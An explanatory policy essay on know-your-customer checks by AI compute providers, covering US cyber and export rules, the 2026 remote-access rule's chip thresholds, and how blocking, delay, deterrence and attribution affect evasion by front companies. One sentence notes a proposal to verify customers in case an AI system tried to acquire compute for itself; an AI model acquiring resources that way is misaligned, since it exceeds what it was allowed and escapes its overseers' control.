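# Blocking, delay, deterrence and attribution as separate goals of customer checks by compute providers

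## Customer checks by compute providers and the rules behind them

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a business takes to find out who a customer is, who controls it and what it wants the service for, and to record the answers. Banks have run such checks for decades. Since about 2021, US officials and researchers have tried to extend them to compute providers, the companies that rent out the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. "Compute" here means the processing power of those chips. Providers range from Amazon, Microsoft and Google to small firms that do little besides renting out AI chips.

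Renting compute works much like renting any other online service. A customer opens an account, gives a means of payment, chooses how many machines it wants and logs in from wherever it is. The chips stay in the provider's building. The customer sends in its software and data, runs any program it likes on part of one machine or on thousands at once, and gets the results back. The provider bills by the chip-hour.

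Governments first took an interest in compute providers' customers because of hacking, which had little to do with AI. President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021) that January, based on a finding that foreign hackers worked from rented US servers, then moved to new ones and destroyed the evidence before investigators could get the records. AI added other reasons. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out that a Chinese company could still rent those chips without the government knowing. The paper also raised a domestic concern. Developers had increased the compute they spent on training by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and most could no longer practically run their own data centres, so a provider's customer list had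 become a fair guide to who was building the most capable models.

Renting also leaves the supplier with more control than selling does. A chip maker cannot take back a chip it has shipped, but a compute provider knows how much each customer uses, because it bills for usage, and can shut off an account the same day.

### The steps of a KYC programme

Suppose a software company registered in Singapore asks a provider in Malaysia for 800 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. What would a full set of checks look like?

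The provider first collects identity details: the company's legal name, registration number and address, the signatory's name, a telephone number, an e-mail address and a means of payment. It then has to verify them. This includes comparing the registration number with the company register and confirming that the signatory acts for the company, since someone else could enter a real company's details.

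The provider next identifies the customer's beneficial owner, the person who in fact owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the contract. For example, a holding company might own all the shares of the Singapore firm, and a larger company in Shenzhen might own the holding company. The provider needs to follow that chain to its end, relying on company registers of very uneven quality and on what the customer chooses to disclose. This is probably the hardest step to do well and the one the newest US rule relies on most.

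The provider then compares the names of the customer, its owners and the signatory with government lists. The main American ones are the Treasury's sanctions lists and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence.

The provider also asks what the chips are for and checks whether the answer fits the customer. A ten-person firm that sells bookkeeping software has no obvious use for 800 H100s. Export lawyers call such a mismatch a red flag, a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. This may be easy, for example if the firm can show that it has just won a large contract, or it may be impossible.

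Customer information goes out of date when companies change hands, usage jumps, or log-ins start to come from another country, so the provider has to watch for changes and repeat some of the checks. How often to repeat them is unsettled even in banking. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, recently proposed changing how often institutions must collect beneficial-owner information on business accounts.

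Executive Order 13984 lists the records a provider should keep about a foreign customer: name, national identification number and address; the source of payment, including the card, account or cryptocurrency wallet; contact details; and the internet addresses from which anybody used or administered the account, with the date and time of each occasion. These records form the audit trail where an investigator would start, even a year later.

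The last steps are reporting and refusal. Egan and Heim propose that providers report to the government any customer that matches a government-written "high-risk" profile. A provider can refuse a customer by declining to open an account or by cutting off an existing customer. A provider can carry out all the earlier steps without refusing anyone, and one that refuses many applicants may still keep poor records of those it accepts.

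### From banking to compute

The practice of checking customers comes from US banking law. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and file reports that investigators could use against money laundering. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress told regulators to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opened an account. FinCEN's Customer Due Diligence Rule, which banks have had to follow since 2018, also requires them to identify each person who owns 25 percent or more of a business that opens an account, and one person who controls it.

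Egan and Heim adapted this model to compute. Banks identify everyone who opens an account, but Egan and Heim proposed checking only customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model, one of the handful of most capable systems. The threshold would be a total number of computational operations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours it bills, and the government would move it as training methods improve. Providers would gather information, look for fraud, keep records and report. The Commerce Department would write the rules with the industry and enforce them. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of US cloud services, arguing that American companies would lose market share and Chinese developers would turn to their own hardware or other suppliers. They preferred to identify who was renting compute and then deny large amounts of it to companies on the Entity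 List.

In a footnote to their 2023 paper, they suggested that providers should check that a customer is a legitimate legal entity, in case an AI system tried to acquire compute for itself.

### The order of 2021 and the proposal of 2024

When Egan and Heim wrote, no US rule required cloud companies to verify their customers' identity. Executive Order 13984 had given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations that would make US providers verify any foreign person who opens an account. The order applies to any rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their choosing, including free trials, so it covers much more than AI chips. It also names resellers, who buy capacity to pass it on, because foreign resellers had made it easier for hackers to avoid detection.

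A separate part of the order lets the Secretary forbid accounts, or attach conditions to them, for foreign persons found to be using or offering US services for cyberattacks. The Secretary may do the same for customers in a whole country where many people use or offer US services for this purpose. The Secretary may not require providers to take these measures until 180 days after the identity regulations become final.

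The Commerce Department published its proposal in January 2024, three years after the order. US providers would have had to write and run a customer identification programme, ensure that their foreign resellers ran one too, and certify this to the department each year. The department could have exempted providers that had an approved programme against abuse. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. This reporting requirement came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025.

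The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration ended, and none appears to have followed. If none has, the proposal has no legal force, and the Secretary's power to restrict accounts, which depends on final identity regulations, remains unused.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export requires something to cross a border, and a rented chip stays where it is. BIS reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology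 to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

This mattered little until the US restricted the chips themselves. In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to chips going to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not say explicitly whether a data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese company was holding them "for" that company. Many in the trade assumed it was not, and so regarded such renting as lawful avoidance rather than evasion. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers of advanced US chips, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes largely to data centres built to serve Chinese customers.

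In January 2025 the outgoing US administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) still told exporters to seek licences for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies, but it let data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the rules keep using the chips they had.

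### The remote-access rule

That changed in November 2026, when BIS announced an interim final rule (one that is binding while the agency still takes comments). BIS filed it for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect on publication on November 19. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries. BIS calls them "super intelligence" chips, the current administration's term for AI chips.

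BIS attached a licence requirement to the hardware rather than banning the renting itself. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chip is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for certain companies. Those are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (China, Russia, Iran and 19 others). BIS decides on applications case by case, and no licence exception applies.

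TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure of how fast a chip calculates. It is the number of operations that the chip can do per second at its peak, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on; a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 gives 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question. BIS did not translate its threshold into hardware, so the lawyers writing in the National Law Review did it themselves:

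| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP. The hypothetical Singapore company, with 800 H100s, would therefore be over the threshold if its ultimate parent is based in Shenzhen. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, but it counted shipped chips, not rented access.

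TPP measures speed, so the threshold ignores how long the chips are rented. A data centre's only restricted customer can rent 700 H100s for a year and stay below the threshold, but crosses it by renting 800 for a week, although the year's rental yields some 45 times as much compute. Egan and Heim's measure, total operations, would rank the year's rental higher. It is also not quite clear whether a data centre must add up the use of all its restricted customers. Some law firms write of access for "a company" and others for "companies", so a data centre with five restricted customers renting 200 H100s each could be above the threshold on one reading and below it on the other. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises the industry to raise the counting method in its comments to BIS. Splitting the capacity among several sites does not avoid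 the threshold, because BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one pool.

Export law brings in customer checks through its definition of "knowledge". A person has knowledge if they are aware that something is highly probable, and BIS has now set out what a chip seller must do to show that it lacked knowledge. The seller must obtain information on the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to hand it over. Those checks must cover whether any customer is under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that control counts as well as ownership, so a provider cannot rely on the share register alone.

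In the example, a server company selling to the Malaysian data centre needs to learn how the data centre screened the Singapore firm, even though the seller has never dealt with that firm, and whether the screening extended to Shenzhen. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS treats the missing answer as a red flag and presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. The seller can rebut the presumption only by resolving the red flag before the sale. A seller that lacks this information now faces the presumption, whereas under earlier trade practice it might have been better off not asking. As a result, a data centre without a KYC programme will find it hard to buy chips. It is less clear how good the programme must be, because BIS asks for "sufficient information" and sellers will have to find out in practice what suffices.

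A licence requirement can also arise when the data centre's customer has no ownership ties to a restricted country but trains or helps train models for a company that does, or supplies models to it, according to Holland & Knight. The same applies when a reseller, front company or other third party between provider and user passes on the access, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A provider therefore has to ask its customers about their own customers, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give it the right to that information.

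If a data centre starts using chips it already has to serve restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs authorisation. Sellers must tell buyers about this rule in advance. BIS also maintains that its 2023 control on chips "for an entity" always covered data centres where a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than half the compute. Lawyers dispute that reading, and BIS has invited companies that understood the control more narrowly to report themselves.

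A data centre may still serve restricted companies above the threshold without a licence if it files a report and the companies use the compute only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for users. A larger gap is that the rule's text does not cover compute rented from data centres in the United States, as the first of the two National Law Review articles points out, because the chips have not left the country. Sanctions law still applies there, but the January 2024 proposal to make American providers verify their foreign customers seems to have made no progress.

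BIS added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. It excluded recipients headquartered in the US. BIS gave data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk "future export restrictions", as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unresolved which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

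## Four goals of customer checks and how they differ

Suppose the Singapore software firm that asked the Malaysian provider for 800 H100s is a front for a company in Shenzhen, which needs a licence to rent that many chips. The Malaysian provider and every other provider might find out who owns the firm and turn it down. The Shenzhen company might instead get its chips half a year late, through an intermediary who charges extra. It might never try to rent the chips, because its lawyers or its helpers in Singapore fear prosecution. Or it might get all the chips it asked for and use them for a year, until an investigator follows the payment records back to Shenzhen.

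These outcomes correspond to four goals: blocking, delay, deterrence and attribution. Two people can agree on every fact about a KYC programme and still disagree about whether it works, if one judges it by blocking and the other by attribution.

### Who has to act differently, and when

**Blocking** means that the forbidden customer gets no access at all. Only providers have to change their behaviour, since blocking can work even if the customer wants the chips as much as before. It takes effect before access begins, or later if a provider discovers the real owner and closes the account. Providers verify identity, trace the beneficial owner and compare names with government lists, but these checks block nobody unless the provider then refuses the customer. Blocking succeeds only if the customer gets no access from any provider, so one refusal is little evidence of success. Ansari (2026),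 in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that a customer turned away by one provider can spread its compute over other providers or other countries. A compliance officer may correctly refuse the Singapore firm, and the Shenzhen company may still be running its software elsewhere a week later.

**Delay** means that the forbidden customer gets access later, at a higher price or in smaller amounts than it would have without the checks. The customer has to look for an intermediary, pay more or make do with fewer chips. Any KYC step that takes effort to satisfy can cause delay, and so can a refusal, because the customer loses the time it spent on the application. The effect starts before access and can continue during it if the provider repeats its checks and the customer has to move. A delay of three months is a modest result and one of two years is a large one, but both are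 relative to the access the customer would have had without the checks, which nobody observes directly.

**Deterrence** means that someone chooses not to break the rule for fear of the legal consequences. That person may be the customer, an intermediary who would have lent its name, or a provider tempted not to look closely. The choice usually comes before access, though a frightened intermediary may pull out later. Collecting and storing identity details and reporting suspicious customers make lies more likely to be discovered, but the penalty comes from the law, not the check. Governments can also use such threats against other governments. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the remote-access rule, lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

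When deterrence succeeds, nobody makes the attempt, so providers have no record of it. They also have no record of a company that drops its plan because the intermediary is too expensive, although under the definitions used here the price rather than the law stopped that company.

**Attribution** means finding out afterwards who was really behind an account, with enough certainty to act on it. The provider contributes mainly by keeping good records, which investigators then have to use. Verifying customers at the start also helps, because a false name gives investigators little to work from. Attribution can succeed without any change in the evader's behaviour, but it takes effect only after access has begun, sometimes long after. Success is a named person or company with enough evidence for a prosecution, a sanctions listing or at least a closed account.

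A provider can pursue attribution without blocking anybody. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models after training, describes a measure short of full KYC in which a platform that sells access to finished models confirms each customer's identity, ties every request to that customer and opens its logs to auditors under set procedures. How much an investigator could learn later depends on how long the platform keeps those logs. *Beyond Training* gives 30 days as OpenAI's default for its abuse-monitoring logs and 90 days as Google's standard period. An investigation that began a year after the requests would have to rely on account and payment records.

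Checking records after the fact does not always achieve attribution. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report to BIS or to accredited auditors, twice a year, how much compute each customer used. They would multiply the chips' peak speed by the number of chips, the seconds they ran and the share of their capacity in use. This would expose a provider that knowingly gave a restricted company too much compute. But the provider totals compute by customer account, so if the account belongs on paper to the Singapore firm, the audit would give an accurate total for that firm without showing whether another company used the compute.

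Proposals often combine several goals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers deny large amounts of compute to unverified customers and log what other customers do, to make access "traceable, auditable, and revocable". Logging serves attribution, while denying and revoking access serve blocking.

### The aims stated in the American rules

Executive Order 13984, President Trump's order against hackers using rented US servers, separates three of the four goals. Its reasons for making providers verify foreign customers and keep records include "to deter foreign malicious cyber actors' use" of US services and "to assist in the investigation" of their transactions. The order's next sentence adds that "in appropriate circumstances" the United States must "also limit certain foreign actors' access".

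The operative sections also treat bans separately from identity checks. Before acting against a foreign person, the Secretary of Commerce must consider whether a milder measure would be enough. Before acting against a whole country, the Secretary must consider whether the United States has a mutual legal assistance treaty with it (an agreement to gather evidence for each other's prosecutors) and how well US officials have been able to get information from there. Presumably the case for a ban is stronger where investigators cannot get evidence, which would make blocking a fallback when attribution fails.

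The order responds to the problem that hackers move on before investigators can get the records. Delay would ease that problem, though the order does not mention it as an aim. If opening a new account took a hacker three weeks instead of ten minutes, investigators would have more time.

The order also uses "deter" more loosely than the definition above. It lets the Secretary exempt providers from the identity checks if their security practices "otherwise deter abuse". *Deterring the Abuse of US IaaS Providers* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) reports that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal called this exemption the "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is the industry term for renting out servers.) An exempt provider might stop a good deal of abuse by spotting it quickly, but it would not need verified names, so an investigator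 might find little in its files.

Identity checks might deter hackers, since criminals do not want anyone to connect them with their activities. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which advises the President, was sceptical. CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure* quotes its view that the requirement "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by malicious foreign actors. According to the working draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (2023), the committee's task was to examine what companies could do voluntarily, so it was perhaps less likely than other bodies to favour a mandate. Even if its forecast is right, it is evidence only against blocking and deterrence, because investigators could become better at finding out who was responsible while abuse continued at the same level.

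The stated aims of the remote-access rule are less consistent. In the rule, BIS writes that it wants to "prevent" certain foreign actors from using advanced computing power, but also that it will "undermine" the ability of restricted companies to get large amounts of it. In its press release, BIS says the rule should ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented". If the aim is to prevent access or make circumvention impossible, the rule failed when the Shenzhen company got its 800 chips, but if the aim is to undermine access, the rule may have worked if the company got them late and paid double.

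### What the provider does and what the goals require

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists four roles for compute providers, which do not match the four goals one to one. As a securer, the provider protects its customers' AI models and data against theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about customers and their usage. As a verifier, it checks who customers are and whether they are doing what they said. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off access.

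Record keeping leads most directly to attribution. Heim and colleagues say it can show governments how AI is developing, tie accounts to real people and companies, and help work out who was responsible after an incident. Enforcement serves blocking and can also serve delay, because a provider may slow a customer down or reduce its capacity until an approval arrives. Verification makes all four goals easier but achieves none by itself. Deterrence depends on somebody outside the provider, such as the Justice Department, being able to punish what the records reveal, so no provider role corresponds to it. The securer's role has little to do with customer checks, although a company that can steal a trained model has less need to rent chips to train one.

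Heim and colleagues argue for separating verification from enforcement. A provider may cut off a customer on a tip from the police without having detected anything itself, and a provider that detects a violation may report it and leave the account open. They also consider reporting to the government a separate duty, since in many cases a provider should keep its records and hand them over only when it receives a warrant or another legal demand.

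They rate both record keeping and closing accounts "highly feasible", because providers already do both. They rate identity verification only "likely feasible", and that rating assumes a rigorous process aimed at the largest customers. So providers already have most of the data needed for attribution, and they can already close accounts, as blocking requires. It is harder to know which accounts to close. Ansari separates KYC from enforcement more sharply, classing it as a form of monitoring that shows who uses compute.

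### Early warning about AI development

Egan and Heim also want know-your-customer checks to give the government warning of sudden advances in AI. With a list of the heaviest compute users, officials would know whom to talk to and when to start preparing.

This is a fifth purpose, because it does not depend on any customer being forbidden. Most of the companies on such a list would be law-abiding American developers whom nobody wants to block, delay, deter or unmask. The government, rather than the customer, has to change its behaviour. The effect comes during access, while the customer is still training its model, and success means that officials learn of a development early enough to act on it.

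Heim and Egan (2023) take the idea further in a comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They suggest collecting figures every six months on how much compute US providers have contracted to each region, including to customers too small for full KYC. A jump in Chinese use could mean that developers were splitting up large projects to stay below the threshold, or sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Providers could produce these totals without tracing beneficial owners, but they would then count the Shenzhen company's chips as Singapore's.

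The amount of compute that matters also differs. Heim and Egan supported 10^26 operations as the initial threshold for KYC. At peak speed, 800 H100s do about 7.9 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 2.5 × 10^25 in a year. The Singapore firm would have to run them at that speed for four years to reach the threshold, but it would pass the remote-access rule's limit on the first day.

### When evasion pays

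One inequality shows how the four goals work together. A company that cannot lawfully get the compute it wants will try to evade the rule if

a(V·e^(−rt) − U) > C + pS

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example | Goal that acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Chance of getting access | 1 | Blocking lowers it |
| V | Value of having access now | 100 | |
| r | Yearly rate at which that value decays | 0.4 | |
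| t | Delay in years | 0.5 | Delay raises it |
| U | Value of the best lawful alternative | 50 | |
| C | Extra cost of evading | 10 | Delay raises it |
| p | Chance that investigators identify the evader | 0.2 | Attribution raises it |
| S | Loss to the evader if they do | 150 | Deterrence works through p × S |

The inequality comes from comparing the company's two options. If it stays within the law, it gets U. If it tries to evade, it gets access with probability a, and by then the access is worth V·e^(−rt). With probability 1 − a it fails and falls back on U. Whether or not it succeeds, it pays C and faces an expected loss of pS. Evading is therefore worth aV·e^(−rt) + (1 − a)U − C − pS, and subtracting U from this gives the inequality.

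The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, and only illustrate how the terms interact. The rule also assumes that the evader estimates all these quantities and acts on the average outcome.

Let the evader be the Shenzhen company. Its best lawful alternative might be Chinese chips, or renting fewer than 758 H100s. An r of 0.4 means that access loses about a third of its value in a year, as competitors move ahead. Because a is 1, no provider ever turns the company away, so the checks block nothing. They can still add cost, delay and legal risk, separately or together:

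| What the checks add | Gain from access, a(V·e^(−rt) − U) | Cost and expected loss, C + pS | Does evasion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | Yes |
| Cost | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Delay | 31.9 | 0 | Yes |
| Legal risk | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Cost and delay | 31.9 | 10 | Yes |
| Cost and legal risk | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Delay and legal risk | 31.9 | 30 | Yes |
| Cost, delay and legal risk | 31.9 | 40 | No |

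No single measure or pair of measures deters the company. With all three in place, it would give up 40 to gain 31.9 by breaking the law, so it complies, even though every provider would have accepted it as a customer.

A single measure would have to be much stronger to have the same effect. Delay alone would have to last about 21 months, whereas a little over three months is enough alongside the other two. Legal risk alone would need a chance of identification above one in three.

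The result is also sensitive to the inputs. Evasion becomes worthwhile again if the chance of identification falls from 20 percent to 14, which lowers the right-hand side to 31, or if the company values access at 110 instead of 100. The same checks can therefore deter one company but not another that values access slightly more.

The lawful alternative matters as much as the penalties. If U falls from 50 to 40, the gain from evading rises to 41.9 and the company goes ahead. The remote-access rule largely closed off large-scale renting in third countries, which much of the trade had treated as a lawful alternative, and so made evasion more tempting for anyone who depended on it. The government can hardly offer restricted companies a better alternative, since the restrictions are meant to limit their compute.

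Partial blocking can make up for a missing measure. If there is no delay but providers turn down half of all such applicants, the gain is 0.5 × 50 = 25 against 40, so evasion does not pay. But the Shenzhen company can apply to more than one provider. If it applies to three, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of catching it, the chance that at least one lets it in is 87.5 percent. The gain rises to 43.75, and evasion pays again if the extra applications cost nothing. The a in the inequality therefore has to cover the whole search for a provider, not just one application.

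The inequality also shows how either deterrence or attribution can succeed without the other. Deterrence depends on the evader's estimate of p. Suppose investigators would identify one evader in five, but the Shenzhen company thinks they would identify only one in ten. It expects to give up 10 + 15 = 25 for a gain of 31.9, so it evades. Deterrence has failed, but attribution will still succeed one time in five. A provider's records might also deter people for years without anyone ever looking at them.

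Intermediaries make a similar calculation. Suppose the helper in Singapore would receive the whole extra cost of 10 as its fee and faces the same one-in-five chance of identification. It should refuse if it would lose more than 50 by being identified. It might also ask for a higher fee to cover its legal risk, which would raise C for the Shenzhen company.

Some evaders, such as a military laboratory under orders to train a model, may set V so high that no realistic cost or penalty outweighs it. Checks might still slow such an evader down, and investigators might identify it later, but only refusal by every provider would block it.

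## Blocking access outright

Blocking is the most demanding of the four goals, because one provider that accepts the Shenzhen company makes all the other providers' refusals ineffective. The other goals can be partly achieved. A six-month delay has some value, and so does identifying one evader in five.

### The arithmetic of many providers

Say that n providers rent out suitable chips and that each refuses a forbidden customer with probability q, independently of the others. All n refuse with probability q^n, so the customer gets in somewhere with probability 1 − q^n:

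| Providers the customer can try | Each refuses 50% of the time | Each refuses 90% | Each refuses 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 18% |

A forbidden customer's chance of getting access rises with the number of providers it can try. If each provider catches nine forbidden customers in ten, a customer who can try three providers gets in 27 percent of the time, and one who can try 20 gets in 88 percent of the time. To hold the customer's chance down to 10 percent, each of three providers would have to refuse 96.5 percent of the time, and each of 20 providers 99.5 percent.

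Real providers differ in strictness, so the exact probability that all of them refuse a customer is the product of their individual refusal rates. One lax provider can therefore greatly raise the customer's chance of getting in. If 19 providers each refuse 99 percent of the time, the customer has a 17 percent chance of getting in. A twentieth provider that refuses only half the time raises that chance to 59 percent.

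A customer is certain to get access if even one provider has neither a duty nor a wish to refuse. The remote-access rule leaves room for such providers because it does not cover data centres inside the United States. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, had warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American data centres. It favoured the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would bring both under export law. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly after the rule came out, predicts that the government will clarify the point, but raises the question of whether Chinese developers will now start renting in Virginia on a large scale.

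### Refusals that go together

Providers check customers against the same company registers and sanctions lists, so their decisions are not independent. A front company with a flaw in its registration will probably fail every provider's checks.

Suppose that eight fronts in ten have a flaw that every provider finds, and that each provider independently has an even chance of detecting each of the other two. A single provider then refuses 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 percent of the time, as before. But a front that applies to 20 providers now gains access only about 20 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when refusals were independent. Two markets with equally strict providers can therefore differ greatly in how well they block access.

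But an evader can try again with a new front company. If each front has an independent 20 percent chance of getting access, five of them give the Shenzhen company a 67 percent chance of getting in. Information about earlier refusals helps only if a provider can recognise that the same evader is behind the new application, which again requires finding the beneficial owner.

Heim and Egan propose that providers share limited customer data to catch a customer that spreads its work over several of them to stay under a reporting threshold. Providers could compare their customer lists through private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the entries the lists have in common. A provider would then learn that a customer close to the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. They limit what is shared partly because competitors that swap customer data may break antitrust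 law. The technique matches names, though, so it would miss a customer using two front companies with different names unless the providers also compared owners.

### Few sellers for very large orders

Customers with larger orders have fewer providers to try. When Heim and Egan wrote in 2023, chips were scarce and anyone who wanted more than 512 usually had to negotiate with the provider. Finishing a training run of 10^26 operations within 60 days would have taken at least 48,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation and cost about $350 million. Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen developers who trained near that scale. They also expected providers to examine a customer more closely if it was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

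In a recent case, Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years, but cancelled in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concerns, according to ChinaTalk. The customer's identity was already known, and few other companies could have offered Tencent a replacement of that size.

The market for Chinese tenants also looks concentrated. ChinaTalk reports that three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge Data Centres the third. If only these two operators could supply a large cluster, and each independently refused nine times in ten, a forbidden customer who tried both would get in 19 percent of the time. But the 94 percent figure covers only where Chinese companies rent now, so it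 doesn't show who else would take them if the Johor operators turned them away.

A customer that splits a large order into many small ones can again choose from a long list of providers. This helps less with training a frontier model, which requires thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so 20 lots of 2,000 chips in 20 buildings are a poor substitute for 40,000 in one. Serving a finished model to users is easier to split, since each copy runs on a small group of chips and the copies can sit in different data centres. Blocking is therefore more realistic against a company that wants to train a very large model than against one that wants to run a model it already has.

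The 800 chips in the running example fall somewhere in between. At Heim and Egan's assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $35 million a year. That is too much for an anonymous sign-up with a credit card, but many more companies could fill such an order than could supply 100,000 chips.

### Cutting off access midway

A provider that accepts the Shenzhen company by mistake can still close the account, but BIS cannot recall a smuggled chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's compute. Heim and Egan, in their comparison of selling with renting, point out that smugglers can also bring chips in by small consignments and buyers can combine them into one cluster.

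Late detection limits the total that a forbidden customer uses. Imagine that the Shenzhen company plans to rent its 800 chips for a year, and that at the end of every month the provider has a 10 percent chance of discovering who owns the firm. The company gets the first month for certain, the second with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.81, and so on. Over twelve months this adds up to

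(1 − 0.9^12) / 0.1 ≈ 7.2 months of use on average.

Suppose a customer hiding its real owner wants compute for a year, and the provider checks at the end of each month and cuts off access if it finds the owner. If each check independently has a 10 percent chance of finding the owner, the customer keeps access for an average of 7.2 months and so gets 40 percent less compute than it wanted. If the chance is 20 percent, the average falls to 4.7 months.

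A company that needs the chips for only two months faces one check before it finishes, so it completes the job 90 percent of the time. Cutting off the account also does not undo the work already done. A customer that has copied out a trained model keeps it, and one that loses access halfway through can resume from its last saved copy if it finds another provider.

Faster detection would help more than stricter admission in such cases. Heim and Egan suggest that providers count chip-hours continuously and issue warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. At the threshold, the provider would cut off any customer that had not passed its KYC checks. This requires only billing data, so the provider does not need to inspect the customer's software. It works well against unchecked customers but badly against those who passed the checks under a false name.

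The power to cut off access also allows the US government to change its mind about customers whom providers accepted lawfully. The remote-access rule's February 2027 deadline for existing customers relies on that power. BIS could not usefully set such a deadline for chips that a Chinese company had bought and installed in China.

### How often checks fail

No one appears to have tested compute providers with fake customers. The best evidence comes from a related industry, corporate service providers, which set up companies for clients. Under international standards, countries should make these firms identify the people behind the companies they create.

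In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies check their customers' identities. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, they sent more than 7,400 e-mails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries and asked what identity documents they would need. They randomly varied the customer's profile and the content of the e-mails. Some customers came from a low-risk country such as Norway. Others worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or had a profile that should have suggested terrorist financing. Some e-mails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra money for confidentiality.

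In 48 percent of replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Providers replied less often to the apparently corrupt official, but those who did reply were less likely to demand certified documents from him. The possible terrorist financier got fewer replies and fewer offers of an anonymous company. Reminding providers of the rules made no difference, even when the e-mail mentioned penalties. Providers who were offered extra money were much less likely to demand certified documents.

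If 22 percent of the compute providers who answered would take a customer with no documents, a customer who heard back from three providers would have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one willing to do so, and a customer who heard back from ten would have a 92 percent chance. This calculation assumes that providers decide independently, which is a fair approximation here because the study found large differences between them.

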